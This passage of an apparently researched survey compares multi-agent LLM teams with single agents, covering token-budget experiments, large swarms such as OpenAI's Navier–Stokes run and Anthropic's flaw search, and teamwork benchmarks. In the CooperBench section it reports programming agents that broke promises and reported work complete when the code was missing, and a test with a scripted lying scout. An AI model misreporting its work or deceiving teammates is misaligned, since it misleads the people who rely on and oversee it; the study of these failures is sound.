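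Measurements of how the teams coordinated barely improved the predictions. An equation with four parameters, covering model capability, number of tools and number of agents, has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.360, while the full equation, with 20 parameters, reaches 0.373. One reason may be that the researchers used the same value of each coordination measure for every task set, so the measures do little more than identify which of the five arrangements was used. An earlier version of the equation, fitted to the first four task sets, had an $R^2$ of 0.513.

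The researchers then tested the equation on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus. For each model, it wrongly predicted that an orchestrator with peer messages would be best.

| Model | One agent | Best team | Predicted best team's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The threshold predicted these results better than the full equation did. GPT-5.2 alone scored right at the 45% threshold and gained little from a team, while the two Gemini models scored well below it and gained 14 points each. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of teams because it compares one single-agent score with the best of four team scores. All three models date from late 2025 and are well behind current ones. As models improve, they will score above the threshold on more tasks, but developers will also try harder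 tasks that fall below it.

### One long line of reasoning

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela tested the data processing argument that a team's messages can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does. They used multi-hop questions, where each answer depends on a chain of facts, from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue whose questions need four linked facts. The agents had no search or other tools.

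The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The limit on thinking tokens ranged from 100 to 10,000 per system. A single agent could use all of its tokens on one line of reasoning, while the agents in a team had to share them.

The five teams worked as follows:

- In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps. Each agent does one step and passes its result to the next.
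- In the subtask team, agents work on separate parts at the same time.
- In the roles team, two agents try to answer the question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- In the debate team, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other's answers, and a judge picks one.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

The table gives average accuracy across the four models and both question sets.

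| Token limit | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. The sequential team is the closest comparison because it also reasons in one chain, though it has to write a message at every step. It trailed the single agent by more than a percentage point at each of these limits.

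Tran and Kiela examined where the single agent and the team differed on 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the team alone on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question. In 23 of the team's 124 losses, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but was dropped before the end. These losses are consistent with failed handoffs, though the single agent also dropped a correct answer in 9 of its 72 losses.

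The results held when the questions were reworded, which makes it less likely that the single agent won by recalling memorized questions. With no limit on thinking, the gap nearly disappeared for Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested. A single agent scored 49.1% and a sequential team scored 48.9%.

### When the teams caught up

Teams led when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Part of that lead arose because the limit was not enforced. On FRAMES, the sequential Gemini 2.5 Pro team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but Google's software reported 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team's average lead at this limit falls from 7.4 points to 3.7.

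Teams also caught up when the researchers damaged the reasoning text before the model wrote its answer. With 70% of the tokens replaced at random, the sequential Qwen3 team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. But real agents rarely have to read text like that. In a more realistic test, with 10, 20 or 30 irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed 2 to 3 points ahead. These results only weakly support the prediction that teams overtake a single agent when its context gets noisy. The experiment didn't test very long contexts, where a team has the most to gain.

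The most interesting exception is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.0% on MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. A single agent prompted to compare several interpretations of the question before answering scored 45.5%, so better instructions closed most of the gap.

It is hard to tell how much of debate's lead came from extra computing. At the 5,000 limit, Google's software reported about three times as many thinking tokens for debate as for the standard single agent. At a limit of 500, debate led by 4.4 points with fewer reported thinking tokens (310 versus 442), but its visible reasoning was 70% longer.

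These counts disagree because Google treats the thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent had a reported count of 1,687 thinking tokens but only about 359 tokens of visible reasoning. The rest may be reasoning that the software counts but doesn't show. Tran and Kiela therefore compare systems by the budget requested.

The limits are also only maximums. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,462 on average and answered 27.1% of questions correctly. Debate used 4,465 and the ensemble used 6,230, and both answered about 24.5% correctly. Matching actual token use would therefore have made the Qwen3 teams look worse.

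### Voting, debate and mixture-of-agents

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a student workshop paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They measured each method's use of computing resources as estimated running time, including the time to move the model's parameters from memory to the processor.

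The study compared four ways to spend extra computation. Self-consistency takes a majority vote among repeated attempts. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. In debate, several agents answer, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. In mixture-of-agents, a first layer of agents answers the question, and agents in each later layer read all the previous layer's answers and write improved ones. A final agent combines the results. All agents were copies of the same model, including those in mixture-of-agents.

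| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 attempts | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Every method could use up to about 20 times the computing of one attempt. Debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten attempts, so it reached its best score with less computing than the best mixture used.

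These differences are small, and with 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise, because all of them answered the same questions. But the researchers tried many combinations of agents and layers, so the best score is partly luck. The stronger evidence is that mixtures did better than voting across a range of settings. For budgets up to three times that of a single attempt, the researchers recommend self-consistency.

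### Whether the two studies conflict

Wunderlich and colleagues compared teams mainly with repeated short attempts, whereas Tran and Kiela compared them with one longer line of reasoning. Debate could beat repeated attempts while one long line of reasoning beats both.

Tran and Kiela's data can be used to test this, because their ensemble also makes repeated independent attempts. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 41.8%, debate 38.8% and the ensemble 33.3%, and the order was the same at 2,000 tokens. So debate beat repeated attempts in both studies, and the choice of baseline explains much of the apparent conflict.

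The ensemble is similar to self-consistency, but a judge picks the answer instead of a vote, and each member gets only a share of the tokens, which may be too few to finish its reasoning. That would explain why the ensemble starts so far behind debate and catches up at 10,000 tokens.

The baseline also can't explain why self-refinement did worse than a single attempt. Self-refinement was the only method in Wunderlich and colleagues' study that let a single agent keep working on one answer. It probably did poorly because the model, Llama 3.1, has no special training in long reasoning and so may gain little from rethinking an answer by itself. Tran and Kiela used models trained to reason at length, which can check and correct themselves as they work.

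For current reasoning models, Tran and Kiela's result is probably the better guide on questions that fit comfortably in one context. However, their single agents usually stopped long before reaching the higher token limits. A developer with money left can't simply raise the limit to get longer reasoning, so repeated attempts or debate become the natural way to spend it. A direct test would compare long reasoning, voting and debate using the same reasoning model, with each method actually using the same number of tokens.

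### One agent with a library of skills

Many teams consist of one model playing several roles, such as planner, programmer and critic. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) asks whether those roles need separate agents or whether one agent can use them as skills. A skill is a description of when to use a procedure, with instructions for carrying it out and sometimes a tool. For example, the single agent follows the critic's instructions when it needs criticism and then returns to the task, all within one history.

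Li converted three small teams of GPT-4o-mini agents into single agents. Each single agent wrote its answer in labeled sections, one for each former role, so one model call replaced three or four.

| Task | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Team's tokens | Single agent's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
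| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. Most of the savings came from not sending the same material to several agents. The tasks were easy, though, and the programming score measured only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a task that takes hours, where the work of every role would accumulate in one history.

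Li converts a team into a single agent only if its agents can work in sequence, see the same history and use the same model. This rules out debate, independent attempts and agents with private information. The single agent also can't reproduce any benefit from a reviewer who hasn't seen the author's reasoning, because it has always seen that reasoning.

A large library of skills can also make it harder for a model to choose the right one. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose reliably up to a certain size, after which its accuracy fell sharply. Similarity between skills caused more confusion than library size alone. It helped to sort the skills into categories, so that the model chose a category first and then a skill.

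### Where a team's gains come from

When a team beats a single agent, several factors may have contributed. The table lists five, each with a control that would isolate it.

| Possible source | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | Let one agent spend as much as the team actually spent, on one long run or on repeated attempts | Removes most gains on multi-hop questions, with debate on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a possible exception |
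| Fresh context | Have one agent do the parts in turn, clearing its history each time and keeping only the notes a worker would have sent | Tested only indirectly, by damaging the reasoning text |
| Diversity | Compare identical agents with agents that differ in model, prompt or information, at the same cost and average ability | Small gains for peers and losses under an orchestrator, without equal ability |
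| Checking | Add the same checker to a single agent's work, or remove it from the team | Fewer omissions and contradictions under an orchestrator |
| Division of labor | Give one agent the same subtasks and roles in a single history | Accuracy about the same on three easy task sets |

The evidence on diversity comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher than a team of only the stronger model. Mixed teams under an orchestrator lost 12.6 points on average. These tests can't separate the effect of diversity from that of ability, because every mixed team included a weaker model.

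These experiments suggest that developers should use the better model for the workers rather than the orchestrator. In all three pairs of models that Kim and colleagues tested both ways, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Wunderlich and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction. A small model that combined the answers of large ones scored 69.6%, compared with 52.9% for a large model that combined the answers of small ones.

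On the finance questions, the orchestrator's team scored 28 points higher than the single agent, and independent agents scored 20 points higher without exchanging any messages. The orchestrator's planning and checking can therefore account for at most 8 points, or about 30% of the gain, unless they also replaced some benefit of working independently. Even those 8 points may partly reflect the larger number of steps. The other 20 could come from extra tokens, fresh context or having three agents look in different places. Running a single agent on the same 50 questions with a limit of 45 steps instead of 10 would show how much of the gain comes from the larger budget.

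## What large swarms have achieved, and how much was due to numbers

The teams in those experiments mostly had three to five agents. The best-known agent runs of 2026 had between 16 and 10,000, and some solved problems that people had worked on for decades. The companies behind these runs wanted results and rarely ran a matched single agent for comparison, so estimates of what one agent would have done rely on indirect evidence, such as smaller runs by the same company or runs of the same design with a weaker model.

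### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time under these equations. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines the run. The agents used an internal model that was still in training. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their own group. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. It also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal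 friction. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of that question in about 50 hours.

OpenAI's staff then stepped in several times. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it was ready. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that was already on sale, then took 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and check it.

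Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after it learned of a method that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using, and that OpenAI denies the allegations.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents produced all of that, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or roughly three an hour. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so each agent probably spent most of its time working alone. The messages can't all have reached every agent, because even at only 100 tokens each, they would have given each agent 270 million tokens to read, about twenty times what it wrote.

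OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits the estimate in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) by the programmer Simon Willison, who calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems in the effort would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same rate.

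### What fewer agents might have done

OpenAI has not published a matched run with a single agent or with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. At 13 million tokens every 88 hours, a single agent would need about 100 years to write the same 130 billion tokens, so the practical alternatives were a smaller group or the same number of agents without messages.

The published facts don't show whether OpenAI needed 10,000 agents to find the proof, or whether the agents needed to work together. If each agent had a 1 in 14,000 chance of finding the proof by itself, 10,000 agents would have had even odds without communicating. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, 300 agents would have succeeded 95% of the time, and OpenAI used far more than it needed. It is also possible that no agent could have found the whole proof alone and that the group assembled it from many agents' partial results.

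Other details of the run suggest that numbers were only part of the explanation. A group about a hundredth of the size solved the Euler problem, also a famous open question, and the larger group started from its solution. Agents used about 170 billion tokens on the problems other than Navier–Stokes, more than on Navier–Stokes itself, but Euler is the only one of those problems for which OpenAI reports a solution. Using a huge number of tokens on a hard problem therefore wasn't enough by itself, although OpenAI cut those attempts short when it moved agents away.

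The effort started because OpenAI's researchers had heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumor was also evidence that a solution was within reach of current methods. Willison suggests that such a rumor may now be enough to trigger millions of dollars of spending.

Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, worked with Claude and Codex for almost a year and solved a related version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. As far as outsiders know, they used far fewer resources than OpenAI's swarm, whose clearest advantage over their project was speed.

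### One agent per problem

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens. That range includes the 13 million that each Navier–Stokes agent wrote on average, so one agent in October used about as many tokens as one of the 10,000 agents in the September swarm.

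| Run | Agents | Output tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | 0.7 billion | $37,000 |
| A typical October result | 1 | 1 to 20 million | $100 to $1,000 |

The Euler row assumes that its agents wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents. The first two costs are based on GPT-6 Astra's public price, and the third is Leech and colleagues' estimate.

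By OpenAI's count, the October model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics for researchers under 40. The release is strong evidence that a good enough model can solve many open problems without a swarm.

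OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and had it try each one once, instead of trying one problem many times. It found 372 results, a success rate of 9%. If failed attempts used about as many tokens as successful ones, all 4,000 together used between 4 and 80 billion, less than Navier–Stokes alone. Evidently, a company should spread its agents over many problems if it wants as many new theorems as possible, but it can't do that if it wants a particular theorem.

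The release also doesn't prove that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes. Perhaps its best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page proof shows that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used much more computing than the usual three hours of ChatGPT Pro time. It is unclear whether the extra computing went to more agents or to a longer run.

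Some of the single agents may also have had help from one another's results. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release, and four other papers cite the zeta result. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how often it told one agent what another had found.

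A single prompt can also start many agents. In July 2026, OpenAI prompted the model to delegate work on another long-standing conjecture to as many as 64 agents at once. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* says that having many communicating AIs work on a proof is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. This benefit comes more from checking than from the number of agents, and it matters less when Lean can check the proof.

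The roughly 3,600 problems that the October model didn't solve would make a good test of teamwork. OpenAI could run 100 independent agents on each of 100 of these problems, then run 100 agents that can exchange messages on each of the same problems. At $100 to $1,000 per agent, those 20,000 runs would cost $2 million to $20 million, roughly what OpenAI spent on the September effort.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

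Anthropic's search for software flaws comes closer to such a test. It compared the 45-agent swarm, which shared a forum and could look anywhere, with independent agents that each had an assigned part of the core code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

The swarm found 12.7 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used 4.2 times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Anthropic adds that roughly half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories, where the independent agents weren't looking. Counting only the core directories, the swarm found about 1.5 times as many flaws per token.

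| Source of the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| More tokens | 4.2 |
| Flaws outside the core directories | About 2 |
| Everything else, including coordination | About 1.5 |
| All together | 12.7 |

Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable within the core directories. The factor of 1.5 is uncertain because one side of the comparison has only 21 flaws, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 1 to 2.4.

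But this calculation counts all of the swarm's tokens, including those it spent outside the core directories. If it spent half of them outside, its yield per token inside was three times that of the independent agents. Everything except tokens and search area therefore improved the yield by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, before allowing for chance.

Coordination is only one possible explanation for that remainder. The swarm's agents built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and could learn from one another through the forum. They could also leave an unpromising file, which doesn't require a forum.

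Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The swarm had therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the same method works here. Of the flaws that the independent agents found, the swarm found 12 in 21, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, where it found about 133, then the total there is about

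$$\frac{133\times 21}{12}\approx 233$$

The two methods together found about 142 of these, which leaves at least 90 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both methods are more likely to find the easy flaws. With so many left, 45 agents could keep searching without often finding the same ones, which would explain why the swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

The choice of model made more difference than coordination could have. A swarm of the same design running Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, found 41 flaws. If the two swarms used similar numbers of tokens, the stronger model found 6.5 times as many flaws per token. For a task like this, where each flaw found adds to the total, the stronger model would be the better buy at up to 6.5 times the price per token.

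Anthropic predicts that specialization and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Its figures are consistent with their already having a modest advantage, but don't establish it.

### Searches of DNA and the web

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a much larger group, about 950 Claude agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A database search is easy to divide, so the number of agents mainly saved time. One agent working at the same pace would have needed about two years and three months.

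It is less clear how much the agents helped choose where to look. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations. The agents had found a new system, but its function was still unknown in early October.

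In a 2025 post, Anthropic reported that its web research system, which uses a team of agents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. The team did especially well on broad searches. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, it divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

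Teamwork may not have been the cause, because the team probably used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. According to Anthropic's post, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a system with several agents about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

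Those percentages come from a different test than the 90.2% gain, and a correlation can't show that a single agent with four times the tokens would have caught up. A single Opus 4 agent could also have filled its context window, which held only 200,000 tokens. The engineers saw separate context windows as the main way to use more tokens on one question. They also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Current models are far more capable than these, and their context windows are five times as large, which weakens one of the main reasons for dividing such a search among agents.

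### A compiler for $20,000

Software is harder to divide because each part has to work with the others. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C from scratch. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. In two weeks the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, for three kinds of processor.

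The team had no orchestrator. Each agent picked the problem that seemed most pressing and claimed it by saving a file in a shared folder. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one.

Then the agents moved on to compiling Linux, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. The agents now ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

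Having many agents therefore helped only after a person had found a way to divide the work. If the work had divided perfectly, one agent would have taken 32 weeks and cost about the same. In practice, a single agent might have cost less, since it would have had no conflicting changes to merge.

A better model again made a difference that more agents might not have made. According to Carlini, the previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all its optimizations turned off. Toward the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

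### What these tasks have in common

Most of these runs had a check that took much less work than the search. Lean confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, so nobody had to read the agents' 2.7 million messages to know that it was correct, though whether anyone can supervise agents that send so many is a separate problem. For the compiler, the checks were test suites and comparison with GCC. In the search for flaws, other agents and an arbiter checked the results, which is less reliable than using a proof checker but still lets a swarm discard many bad ones. Without a check, 10,000 agents would mostly produce work that people had to review themselves.

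A failed attempt also did little damage in most of these cases. An agent that follows a hopeless approach to a proof or searches a file with no flaws wastes only its own tokens. One success was enough for Navier–Stokes, and in the search for flaws, each flaw found added to the total.

The agents in the more successful runs also had different things to do, often because a person arranged it. OpenAI assigned different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches. Carlini randomized the files. The main exception is the flaw-hunting swarm, whose 45 agents all had the same prompt and divided the work themselves. However, they had 15 projects with plenty of flaws to choose from.

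Adding agents has helped less on tasks where all the parts must fit together and no test can measure the quality of the whole. Anthropic had swarms of different sizes each build one fantasy game, and all the games were bad.

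## Tests of whether agents can work as a team

When a swarm of agents builds a bad game, the cause could be poor teamwork or poor judgment about games. Teamwork benchmarks try to separate the two by using tasks that one agent can do when it has all the material. If several agents do worse with the same material divided among them, the difference measures how much dividing it hurt performance. How much this matters to a developer depends on whether the work needed to be divided.

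### Facts that only one agent has

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile test for human groups in 1985. Every member gets the same shared facts, which favor a wrong option, plus private facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts, and nobody tells the members which of their facts are private.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ran the test with AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose which of three places to take refuge in. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream is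 about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

On three tasks that divided the facts among team members, GPT-4.1 agents were right less than 1% of the time before discussion and 23% afterward. A single agent with every fact was right 73% of the time. Human groups improved from 13% to 39%, compared with 60% for people who had every fact. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. People have long found such tasks hard too. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member has.

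As with failed handoffs, small failure rates compound when a group needs every fact. If each of four agents mentions its fact 75% of the time, the group hears all four facts only 32% of the time. A model that finds the answer 73% of the time when given all the facts would then be right 23% of the time, the same rate as the GPT-4.1 groups.

Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing was the main problem by having the software add all of an agent's facts to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-4.1 gain is probably exaggerated, since groups of four scored about 32% on a wider set of tasks, but 92.6% is still far above 32%. Telling agents to share everything worked much less well, and GPT-4.1 reached only 47% on the original three tasks. It worked better to require each agent to state one or two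 relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1 groups then scored 80% on the 18 tasks.

Larger groups did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51% for groups of three GPT-4.1 agents and 2% for groups of seven, but the two group sizes were tested on different tasks, and groups of seven had only five.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents scored 30.1%, while single agents given every fact scored 80.7%. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67%, while a single agent running the same model scored 98%.

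In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of newer models in groups of four, which chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent given every fact was right nearly 100% of the time. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss, as we would expect if most of their members based their votes on the shared facts.

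Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do better on this test. The jump to 85% supports that for its best model, but Li and colleagues found that individual ability didn't reliably predict how well groups did. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports an extreme case. Its agents were told to help one another and would lose nothing by doing so, but groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for groups running the smaller o3-mini.

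### An informant who lies

In another of Anthropic's tests, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that any source might be unreliable.

The listener always works alone, so the baselines are two simple rules. One trusts every report, and the other ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, accuracy on the route task fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

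More trust between agents helps in the hidden-profile test, where the lone dissenting agent has the decisive fact, but hurts here because that agent is lying. Anthropic therefore argues that raising or lowering trust in general would fix one problem and worsen the other.

A short calculation shows how an agent could do well on both. Suppose the shared facts make option A the better choice with probability 80%. A teammate then reports a fact that, if true, makes B certainly better. If the listener believes the report with probability $t$, B is the better choice with probability

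$$t+0.2(1-t)$$

which exceeds one half when $t$ is above 0.375. The listener should therefore switch to B even if it thinks the report is somewhat more likely to be false than true. A report that two other scouts contradict is different. With only one liar among the four, the two can't both be lying, so $t$ is zero. The listener doesn't know that there is only one liar, but two against one is still strong evidence.

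The listener needs to notice whether others have contradicted a claim or just haven't confirmed it. Mythos 5 had the best results in both tests, so a model can apparently improve on one without getting worse on the other.

### Decisions from contracts, company filings and tax rules

Hidden-profile tasks are short puzzles, but *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test from real legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each task, the researchers identified a set of facts that is enough to reach the right decision only if none is missing. A payroll tax question, for example, depends on the tax rules and on several payments, including $5,012 to a man named George.

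Researchers compared three conditions, using eight models and documents from 12 collections. In the first, one agent received all the necessary facts. In the second, each agent received one fact, and a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time and made the decision. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than in the first. In the third, the agents had to find their facts in excerpts they were given, which lowered the success rate by another 19.9 points.

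Only the first drop clearly measures teamwork, because a single agent that had to find the facts in the same excerpts would probably miss some of them too. GPT-5.5's first drop may be slightly inflated, since Park and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved at least once with all the facts.

Some of the loss came from the coordinator's questions. On the finance tasks, Park and colleagues compared the coordinator with a rotation in which agents took turns speaking about the whole problem. The rotation did 17.8 points better when each agent had one fact and 31.4 points better when one agent had all the facts but one. In the second case, nearly every agent that was needed spoke, but the coordinator asked narrow questions and the agents answered only those. When Park and colleagues told the agents to report on every kind of evidence they had, most of the additional loss disappeared.

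Messages from agents with nothing useful to contribute did even more damage. In one version of the tax task, some agents had excerpts that contained none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time when their messages were included. When Park and colleagues deleted those messages, kept everything else the same and had the model decide again, it was right 68.9% of the time. Disclosing everything worked well in the hidden-profile tasks, where each agent had only a few short facts, but it could make decisions worse when agents have long documents that are mostly irrelevant.

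### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests pairs of programming agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents add different features to separate copies of the same open-source project. They can message each other but can't see each other's changes. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair passes only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

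Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the tasks, about half as many as one agent that wrote both features. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly raise the pass rate. The agents were better at agreeing on who would edit which lines than on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values to use.

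Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

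On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the pass rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added another feature, as in the main test, some of that drop is expected because more features have to work. If each feature works 83% of the time, two will both work 69% of the time and four will all work 47% of the time. The remaining 17-point drop, from 47% to 30%, would be due to working in a larger group.

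Later tests used newer models and gave the pairs more help.

| Model | One agent | Two peers | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | 25% | Not tested |
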